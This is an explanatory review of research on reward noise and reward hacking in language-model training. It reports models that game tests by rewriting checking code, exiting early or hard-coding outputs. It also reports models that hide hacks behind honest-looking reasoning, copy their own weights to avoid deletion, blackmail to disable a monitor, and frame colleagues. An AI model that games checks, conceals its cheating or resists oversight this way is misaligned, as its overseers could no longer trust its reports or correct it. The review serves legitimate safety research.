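Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the cleaned set, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels. It also scored 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The MATH-500 difference is the most reliable because 9 points there is 45 problems, while 10 points on the two years of AIME is only 6.

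Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong labels with correct ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100 per cent, and they found no level below which the errors were harmless. These results allow a rough check of their claim that right labels among the wrong ones explain the earlier result. In *Spurious Rewards*, wrong labels came within 5 points of correct ones on MATH-500, and after the cleaning the gap was 9. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of wrong labels, having 16.4 per cent of the labels right would explain only about 1.6 points of the 4-point difference between those gaps. The rest may come from differences in training settings or from chance. The cleaning also cannot explain the gain from coin flips, which used no labels.

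Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong labels made a model more consistent but not more capable. They measured how many problems the model could solve using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained one only when k was 1, and with more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points. Training on correct labels, by contrast, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

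The training reward alone would not have shown this. The model received 149 per cent more reward with wrong labels than with correct ones, because each wrong label was an answer it already tended to give. Its outputs also became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

Random labels did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer in the key with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. This differs from the coin flips in *Spurious Rewards*, which gave every answer the same chance of a reward. Here, an answer earned a reward whenever it matched the random number, which correct answers almost never did. If only one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. These accidental matches may explain the drop, though Zhu and Kang did not isolate the cause.

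### One question under two kinds of error

Suppose a training question asks how many whole numbers divide 36. The answer is 9, but a model that counts the divisors in pairs may count 6 twice and get 10. Say the model answers 9 half the time, 10 in 30 per cent of cases and something else in the rest. In one training run, each time the question comes up, there is a fresh 20 per cent chance that the experimenters reverse the rewards for the whole group of answers. In another, the verifier works perfectly but the answer key lists 10.

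| Answer | Share of answers | Average reward, 20% of groups reversed | Reward, key says 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |

With random reversals, the verifier accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the question comes up ten times, the model is pushed towards 9 about eight times and away from it twice, so the errors average out. With the wrong key, the verifier accepts none of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so J is −0.6, and the model is pushed towards 10 all ten times. As the model gives 10 more often in place of other wrong answers, J falls towards −1.

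An average over the whole training set can hide this harm. If a fifth of the questions have wrong keys of this kind and the rest have perfect ones, the verifier accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 12 per cent of wrong ones. The overall J is then 0.68, which is better than for the set with random reversals. But the tolerance view's remedy, training with more compute, helps the model recover from random reversals and entrenches the mistake on questions with wrong keys.

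Rescaling the rewards doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues' forward correction gives every accepted answer one weight and every rejected answer a lower one, so the answer 10 still ranks above the answer 9. Zhu and Kang tested this correction and four other modified algorithms on a dataset with 50 per cent wrong labels. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, even though the forward correction used the true error rates.

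Errors can also average out between questions. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, scores levelled off within the first 150 steps. With batches of 128, those steps cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so few questions had probably been repeated by then. The reversals probably cancelled because most of the other questions pushed the model in the right direction. Errors from wrong answer keys average out in the same way, as long as most keys are right. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost roughly 3 points on MATH-500, about as much as Lv and colleagues' model lost with 40 per cent reversals. The two papers used different models and different errors, but they disagree partly over whether to call such a loss small.

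A wrong key also can't reward a wrong answer unless the model gives that answer. If the key for the divisor question were 517, every answer would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a label "active" if the model can match it and "inactive" otherwise. The wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards* were active by design, since they came from the model's own answers.

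### Mistakes made by people

Human annotators also make mistakes that a model can match. Zhu and Kang studied these mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs each question about a database with a SQL query meant to retrieve the answer. They took 600 training examples at random and corrected 372 of them, or 62 per cent. One author proposed each correction and another checked it.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 examples and on the corrected 600. On a separate test set with corrected answers, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This is the best evidence that wrong answer keys matter in practice, because the errors were real and every model scored lower when trained on them. Each run went through the 600 examples ten times, so any errors were repeated. But 62 per cent of the original examples were faulty,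 so the experiment can't show how much a few per cent of errors in a well-kept dataset would lower scores.

### Revisions and later methods

Neither of the groups that Zhu and Kang criticised appears to have replied directly. Shao and colleagues had revised their paper in February 2026, shortly before the criticism appeared. In the new abstract, they no longer give the 24.1-point gain from wrong labels, and they warn that large gains on Qwen from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they recommend training with spurious rewards as a control. If a new method beats the starting model but not random rewards, it may only have brought out behaviour the model already had.

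Other researchers have tried to repair the labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports that questions with right and wrong labels improve alike early in training and diverge later. Its method, Online Label Refinement, uses that early period. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework that includes a version of the method, describes it as tracking the model's most common answer to each question and replacing the label with that answer if it stays the same while its share of the attempts grows. The method improved reasoning at several levels of noise, but it needs the model's most common answer to be right. In the wrong-label set from *Spurious Rewards*, the label is the untrained model's most common answer, so the method would find nothing to correct until another answer became more common.

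Egashira and colleagues reached a compatible result for verifier errors in May 2026. Training slowed, levelled off early or collapsed depending on which outputs the verifier consistently misjudged, and the overall error rate did not predict which of these outcomes occurred.

A tolerable error rate is therefore of little use unless the kind of error, the model and the benchmark are also specified. With 30 per cent of rewards reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B did about as well on MATH-500 as it did with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B scored zero. Yet in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with noisy rewards as with clean ones.

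## The view that small flaws teach lasting cheating

The experiments with wrong labels and reversed rewards measured how many problems a model could solve after training. Research on how models behave after learning from bad examples has been less reassuring. Some models that learned one kind of misbehaviour went on to show other kinds that were not in their training. In one experiment, about 190 examples of cheating among 15,599 were enough to start a model toward cheating almost every time.

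### Insecure code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies didn't warn them about it. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, so there was no grader or reward. The model then praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

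Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure replies to the same requests. The other learned from the insecure replies, but the users now asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned. They suggested that insecure code written on request can be explained without assuming bad intentions, while unrequested insecure code can't. An exploit resembles the unrequested code because the user would object to it too.

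The second comparison now looks less clear-cut. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions with classroom wording like that in the training data, GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the original result and found that bad advice had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. Every field produced misalignment, which they define as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

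One of the eight fields was mathematics, which makes these results more comparable to the experiments with wrong answer keys. However, GPT-4o had written the answers in those fields to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers and code written by people, it gave misaligned answers only if training had also made it somewhat incoherent. Training on ordinary mistakes therefore seems less dangerous than training on deliberate ones.

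### Cheating that harms nobody

Few developers would train a model on insecure code or dangerous advice on purpose, but many have trained models with scoring methods that a model can exploit. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless cheating would spread too. The researchers built 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of task, such as writing an email or a simple function. In each one, the user explains how they will score the reply, and the assistant games the score. If the user checks for polite phrases, for instance, the assistant writes a poor email full of them. The researchers removed dialogues in which the assistant lied or gave harmful advice, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on the rest, again by imitation and without reinforcement learning.

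The hacking spread beyond the training tasks. The models exploited new scoring methods and preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. When they had to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. Taylor and colleagues also had a trained model play chess through a computer's command line, where cheating meant reading the chess program's code, finding a weakness and changing the game to fake a win. The model attempted this in 94 per cent of games, even without a prompt to cheat.

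Training made the model more inclined to cheat but less able to do it. When explicitly prompted to cheat, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent before training. A comparison model trained on honest examples had similar trouble, so training on short dialogues had probably made both models worse at longer tasks.

Taylor and colleagues report broader misalignment in GPT-4.1. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to avoid deletion by copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. It gave misaligned answers less often overall than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it tried to copy its weights more often.

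Training GPT-4.1 only on the coding hacks did not produce broader misalignment, which took a wide variety of hacks to cause. This is reassuring for developers who use RLVR. But both the hacking and the misalignment persisted when the training data was heavily diluted with ordinary dialogues, so a model might not need to cheat on every task to be affected.

### A trace of cheating in the demonstrations

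*Countdown-Code* adds reinforcement learning to imitation. Developers often have a model imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts at their arithmetic task from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks. Without being asked to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Filtering by the proxy reward could not remove the hacks, because a successful hack earns that reward by definition.

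Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Every problem could be hacked, but only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to do it. The other six got better at the real task. This is evidence for the tolerance view, although the paper supports the opposite one. For most of these models, an exploitable reward did no visible harm to their behaviour as long as they had not seen anyone exploit it.

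The results changed when the models first imitated o4-mini's solutions. Their hack rates were still close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but several rose within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.3 per cent when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85.0 per cent when it sampled more freely. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain that model's low rate, but they did not test this.

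The demonstrations probably mattered because GRPO can reinforce a hack only if the model tries one. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem. If a model hacks once in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 1,250 contains a hack. If imitation raises this to 1.2 per cent of attempts, about one group in 11 does. With 32 problems in a batch, that is roughly three groups at every training step, compared with one group every 39 steps. (The two hack rates here are only illustrations, since the measured rates were too close to zero to tell apart.)

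Once hacking is common, it also earns reward more reliably than honest attempts on problems the model can usually solve, because replacing the checking code works every time and the model sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong.

This explains why the true reward fell for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B as they began hacking, and why it levelled off for the two models that hacked without demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate was 96.3 per cent, so it genuinely solved at most 3.7 per cent of the problems. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its demonstrations and repeated the training, it solved about 78 per cent and hardly hacked.

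The fall in true reward doesn't show that the model had forgotten how to do arithmetic. In one example, it tried a few combinations, rewrote the checking code and left the expression blank. That answer would also fail with the test file locked, but it is little evidence of what the model could solve if it kept trying.

### The share of hacks and the number of hacks

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks among the demonstrations. They kept the total at 2,000 and replaced honest demonstrations with hacks to reach 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The table compares the resulting hack rates with those from their other experiments.

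| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | About 190 hacks in 15,599 | 100 hacks in 2,000 | 200 or 400 hacks in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No hacking learned | Under 20% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No hacking learned | – | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 60% | – | About 19% | About 45–52% |

All three models began hacking later when only 5 per cent of the demonstrations were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks matters, whereas earlier work on data poisoning found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size. But because the total was held at 2,000 demonstrations, doubling the share also doubled the number of hacks, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

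The results for Llama-3.2-3B support their conclusion better. The model hacked much more after training on 100 hacks in a small set than after training on about 190 in a large one. But the large set also involved more imitation training overall, which could have affected the result in other ways.

The Qwen2.5-3B result is a reason for caution. The model hacked about 60 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, but only 19 per cent when 5 per cent of its demonstrations were hacks. The honest demonstrations may have reduced its hacking more than the hacks increased it. Khalifa and colleagues report no run with 2,000 entirely honest demonstrations. Such a run would show how much of each model's hacking came from the hacks it had seen.

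### Transfer to ordinary programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the cheating would carry over by evaluating three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. A language model then judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by returning the expected outputs without computing them.

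After both stages of training, the share of passing programs that cheated had risen from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3 per cent after imitation to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were 10 to 14 per cent.

The form of the cheating also changed. On the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B had almost always replaced the checking code. In one HumanEval problem, the task was to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returned 1. Khalifa and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy reward, not just a single technique.

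That is plausible, but the test stayed close to the training. Both prompts showed the model a solution file and a test file, asked for edited versions of both, and stated that only passing the test would earn a reward. The models had therefore cheated on new problems in a familiar format, which does not show that they would cheat regardless of setting.

Measuring cheats as a share of passing solutions may also exaggerate the increase. Suppose a model passes the visible tests on 60 of 100 problems, and 2 of those passes are cheats, a rate of about 3 per cent. If training leaves it with 12 honest passes and 8 cheats, the rate becomes 40 per cent, although the number of cheats has only quadrupled. Khalifa and colleagues chose this measure so that a model too weak to pass any tests would not look honest, but a loss of programming skill can also raise the rate.

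### Misalignment from reward alone

Imitation cannot account for every case of broader misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which language models that learned to hack in the company's production environments became emergently misaligned. The models discovered the hacks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues could not check this on Anthropic's own models or environments, and when they tried to reproduce it with open models, the misalignment was less consistent.

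Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B and no demonstrations of hacking. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt described how to pass anyway, either by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt, and their misalignment had risen as they learned. Misalignment did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to hack, and models trained with the loopholes closed were less misaligned.

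One of their tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to block a system that would monitor its thoughts. In another, the model worked at a trading firm and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Both tests measure behavior well outside the training task. But the training was extreme, because honest work earned no reward and the prompt explained how to cheat.

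Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They trained o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, on insecure code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. Misalignment increased during training, and some models described themselves in their written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy". A reward is only a number, so it could not have supplied a personality in the way that example replies might. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had some representation of bad character from pre-training and that the reward made it more active. However, their grader rewarded the opposite of what a good grader would, which is very different from a good grader with a small flaw.

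Their experiments with actual reward hacking gave a milder result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that cheated on unit tests. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning with a weak grader and was cheating about 80 per cent of the time by the end. Both models scored zero on the main misalignment test, a set of 44 questions. But both were more likely than models that had not learned to hack to pretend they had used tools they lacked and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

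Imitation and reinforcement therefore had much the same effect when the cheating was confined to code. This fits the finding by Taylor and colleagues that coding hacks alone did not make GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny found broader effects from coding hacks, but they tested the model in scenarios where it could act as well as in conversations. A set of 44 questions might have missed some of those effects.

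### How long the effect lasts

Some of the damage is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the main questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent.

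Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment could remain hidden. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then answered the standard questions almost perfectly. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompt look more like the insecure code data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This was about ten times the rate without the formatting. The rate was still low, but a model that was not trained on the insecure code gave no misaligned answers.

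The cheating in *Countdown-Code* was also hard to detect before it returned. A developer who measured Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate after the imitation stage would have found almost no cheating.

### What a percentage of bad examples means

There is no single share of bad examples below which a model is safe. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000 and found that misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, while for code it appeared only when 75 per cent was insecure. A pattern of activity in the model linked to morally dubious characters had already strengthened when 5 per cent of the examples were bad.

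The threshold also depends on how researchers test the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o learned from insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the Python formatting, 22.3 per cent were misaligned when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, and some misalignment appeared when only 5 per cent was. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models became clearly misaligned when half of its training data was ordinary chat. The chat data may have prevented misalignment, or limited it to prompts that nobody tried.

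Bad examples also differ in how much they influence a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. The same 5 per cent share of bad examples can therefore do more damage to one model than to another.

The 1.2 per cent in *Countdown-Code* is also a share of the demonstrations the models imitated, not of the training environments. During reinforcement learning, the models could hack every problem. The demonstrations made a model more likely to try a hack early on, and the environments determined how often an attempt earned reward.

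The second share matters because it affects whether cheating earns more than honest work. Suppose a fraction e of the environments have editable tests, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p in every environment. Editing the tests earns 1 where they are editable and 0 where they are locked. If the model cannot tell which is which, editing earns e on average and honest work earns p, so training favours editing only when e is greater than p. A model that solves 60 per cent of its problems would learn to cheat only if more than 60 per cent of the environments were exploitable, but for a model that solves 5 per cent, the threshold would be 5 per cent. Leaving tests editable is therefore riskier on hard problems. In *Countdown-Code*, e was 1, so hacking earned more on average than honest work for any model that sometimes failed.

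If the model can recognise an editable test file, this protection disappears. Editing then earns 1, against p for honest work, wherever it is possible, even if that is only one environment in a hundred. The model would learn to cheat more slowly because it would have fewer chances, but honest work in the other 99 environments would not discourage it from cheating in that one. A developer who knows that 1 per cent of the environments have a loophole would still need to find out whether the model can recognise those environments, and whether what it learns there spreads to the rest.

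## The view that what is learned is narrower than bad character

Several groups have trained models that hack reliably and found little sign of bad character. They agree that flawed rewards teach cheating but question how far the cheating spreads. Their models cheat on unfamiliar programming tasks, and some follow a grader's preferences more closely than before. When there is no score to win, most behave much as they did before training.

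### A reproduction with open models

In March 2026 Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment on emergent misalignment, using models and software that outsiders can inspect. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The tasks were programming problems hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them.

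Every problem had the same three loopholes, which Golechha and colleagues copied from Anthropic. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or change the test software so that it reported a pass.

The models learned about these loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted runs, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the document runs, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented blog posts, news articles and papers about the loopholes, then gave it no hints during reinforcement learning. All four models learned to hack in most of the prompted runs. In the document runs, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

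### One test behind the average

Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six misalignment tests adapted from Anthropic's and averaged the results. Two of the tests give the model a chance to act. In Frame Colleague, it can frame a co-worker, and in Monitor Disruption, it can interfere with a system that monitors it. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

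| Model | Source of the hacks | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |

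In the first Olmo 7B run, Frame Colleague accounts for 10.8 (65/6) of the 12.8 points. The model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley and colleagues' questions, and from the published scores it appears to have scored about zero on two of the other tests. GPT-OSS 20B was weak on a different test, Monitor Disruption, which it failed 18 per cent of the time.

A model with a generally bad character should do badly on more than one test, so these results suggest that the model learned something narrower. But a model that frames a colleague in 65 per cent of trials is still unsafe, and an average of 12.8 per cent makes that behaviour look milder than it is.

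The scores also depend on the judge. Anthropic's original judges had marked gibberish and confused answers from open models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues replaced them with Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to flag only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. The stricter standard removes false alarms but could miss milder misconduct, and the change makes the figures hard to compare with Anthropic's.

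These models may also be hard to make broadly misaligned by any method. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, Olmo's average score rose by only about 4 points.

The models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. Golechha and colleagues added phrases to the instructions of a misaligned Olmo 32B. Phrases suggesting an evaluation reduced its misalignment more than phrases asking it to behave well, but the effects were small and the researchers tried this on only two models.

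### Baselines that moved

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour even if the model never hacks. To control for this, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the loopholes closed. In the document runs, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than this no-hack baseline. Olmo 7B had higher scores, but its baseline had drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the evidence that hacking was responsible is weaker.

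The prompted runs are harder to interpret because their no-hack baseline used a KL penalty of 0.02, while three of the four most misaligned runs used none. Any difference between those three runs and the baseline could come from the hacking or from the missing penalty.

The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own models. GPT-OSS 120B therefore became more misaligned without learning to hack. In a third set of runs, in which the researchers mistakenly combined the documents and the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B did learn to hack, but its misalignment score fell significantly. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if hacking made models misaligned.

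### Hacking behind honest-looking reasoning

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that some models reasoned as if they were solving the problem, then submitted a hack. They compared two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in the KL penalty. Both models hacked at similar rates, but the one with the penalty hid its hacking much more often, even though its instructions required its reasoning to match its output.

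A plausible reason is that the penalty applies to every departure from the model's original way of writing. A hack may take only a few lines of code, whereas rewriting a long chain of reasoning to mention the hack would add a larger penalty and no extra reward.

Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment in runs without the penalty, where the model reasoned openly about hacking. They suggest that a model that hacks without reasoning about it may have memorised a habit, which would spread less. This explanation is tentative and based on a few runs. In their prompted results, Olmo 7B scored 4.0 per cent without the penalty and 4.3 per cent with it, so the penalty made little difference for that model. Hidden hacking still matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch cheating.

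### Many kinds of hack

Because the same three loopholes worked on every problem, a model could succeed by memorising one of them. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used more varied programming environments, many of which required the model to work out a hack specific to the problem. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, using only reinforcement learning, with no documents or prompts that revealed the hacks.

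Both models found hacks easily. Some hacks overwrote the test data or read the expected outputs and printed them. On a task that asked for a compression program, one hack saved the data to a file, returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and read the file back when asked to decompress it. The researchers had designed one environment so that no single hack would always work, but both models found one that did, by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack, while Kimi never announced one.

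Both models cheated more often than their untrained versions on several tests that were not part of the training, including a chess game and the dialogues from *School of Reward Hacks*. In one new task, a model mostly did the long calculations before the timer started and then reused the answers. The researchers had expected it to speed up the calculation by using more processors than it was allowed.

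Yet the models showed almost no change on tests of character. They gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, and their stated goals did not change. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions. Results on another benchmark were too noisy to interpret.

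Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause misalignment. Partway through training, they began telling the model that hacking was unacceptable and a sign of a "broken, misaligned model". They reasoned that a model rewarded for defying this instruction might learn to defy good instructions in general. The hack rate dropped briefly and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the character tests still showed no misalignment, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned the instruction.

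A model that scores near zero on a misalignment test may still have changed internally. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on hacks, and it scored zero on their main misalignment test. Yet the internal activity they associate with morally dubious characters was stronger in this model than in a comparison model, though weaker than in openly misaligned models.

Their other experiment supports the narrower view. They used a version of GPT-4o that had been trained to comply with almost any request and already gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time. Training it on examples of hacking raised that rate, but the misaligned answers were mostly the same few kinds as before, such as insults and dangerous instructions. Training on harmless human-written data had a similar effect, so the increase may have had little to do with hacking.

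### A toolkit or a drive

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them. They argue that a model with a general drive for reward should improve on every test where it can game the score, but their models improved a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. The models did best on programming tasks and on tasks where the scoring method was fairly obvious.

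In one maze task, a model could search the computer, find the file that calculated the reward, and exploit it. The trained models rarely looked, but they succeeded when they did. Elsewhere, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov had slightly penalized long answers during training, which may have discouraged the models from exploring.

A different kind of test suggests a broader change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader wants. They studied two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research supplied. These models started from the same two base models and may be the ones Yudelson and Ivanov trained.

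The method uses two copies of a model. The first copy trains on invented documents according to which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then write short programs, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

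The gap is positive if a model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the user. The comparison with the user matters because a helpful model might adopt the grader's style if it assumes users want it too.

The gap between grader and user was 29 points in the original GPT-OSS 120B and 83 in the reward hacker. Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. Averaged over all three comparisons, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

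Both findings can be right. The documents gave the models a clear belief about what the grader would reward, and the models could act on it without further effort. In the maze, a model had to search for that information first. Reward-hacking training may therefore have made the models more inclined to do what the grader rewards without making them persistent in finding out what that is. Yudelson and Ivanov's results fit this explanation, since their models improved most where the scoring was easy to guess.

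However, Højmark and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks. The pattern was weaker on some longer tasks, and on one of them Kimi's gap shrank or became negative, though the margins of error were wide.

### Why misalignment might have failed to appear

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for why they found less misalignment than Anthropic did.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
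|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS and Kimi resist this kind of misalignment | GPT-OSS 120B also changed little in the prompted runs by Golechha and colleagues | Both models became misaligned after imitating insecure code |
| Varied hacks teach separate techniques, while a few simple hacks teach the model to see itself as a cheat | Broad misalignment has appeared with simpler hacks | Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied |
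| Nearly all the tasks were software engineering | The models hacked much more on software tasks | Other groups found misalignment after training only on code, and hacking did spread to some other tasks |
| The training was too short or badly tuned | Kimi was hard to train, and the KL penalty may affect misalignment | GPT-OSS learned to hack reliably |
| The models had not read about the hacks beforehand | Anthropic and Golechha and colleagues used documents and found more misalignment | Both also found misalignment using prompts alone |

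The second explanation also conflicts with *School of Reward Hacks*, in which training on a wide variety of hacks produced broader misalignment but training on coding hacks alone did not. Those models learned by imitation, though, so variety may have a different effect in reinforcement learning.

The last explanation seems stronger if prompts have the same effect as documents, as Yudelson and Ivanov suggest they might. Either could teach a model to treat hacking as a recognised kind of misconduct before it starts to hack. Jose and Stastny, whose prompts also described the hacks, found broad misalignment too. Wang and colleagues found only milder effects in o3-mini, which learned to hack during reinforcement learning with a weak grader.

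The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A direct test would train the same model in the same environments twice, once with a description of the hacks and once without, and match the final hack rates. Yudelson and Ivanov's late warning against hacking isn't this test, because they introduced it when the model already knew how to hack.

### Knowing how to hack and choosing to

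The choice of model affects whether cheating spreads at all, even to other coding problems. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the program really works. EleutherAI first trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for hacks.

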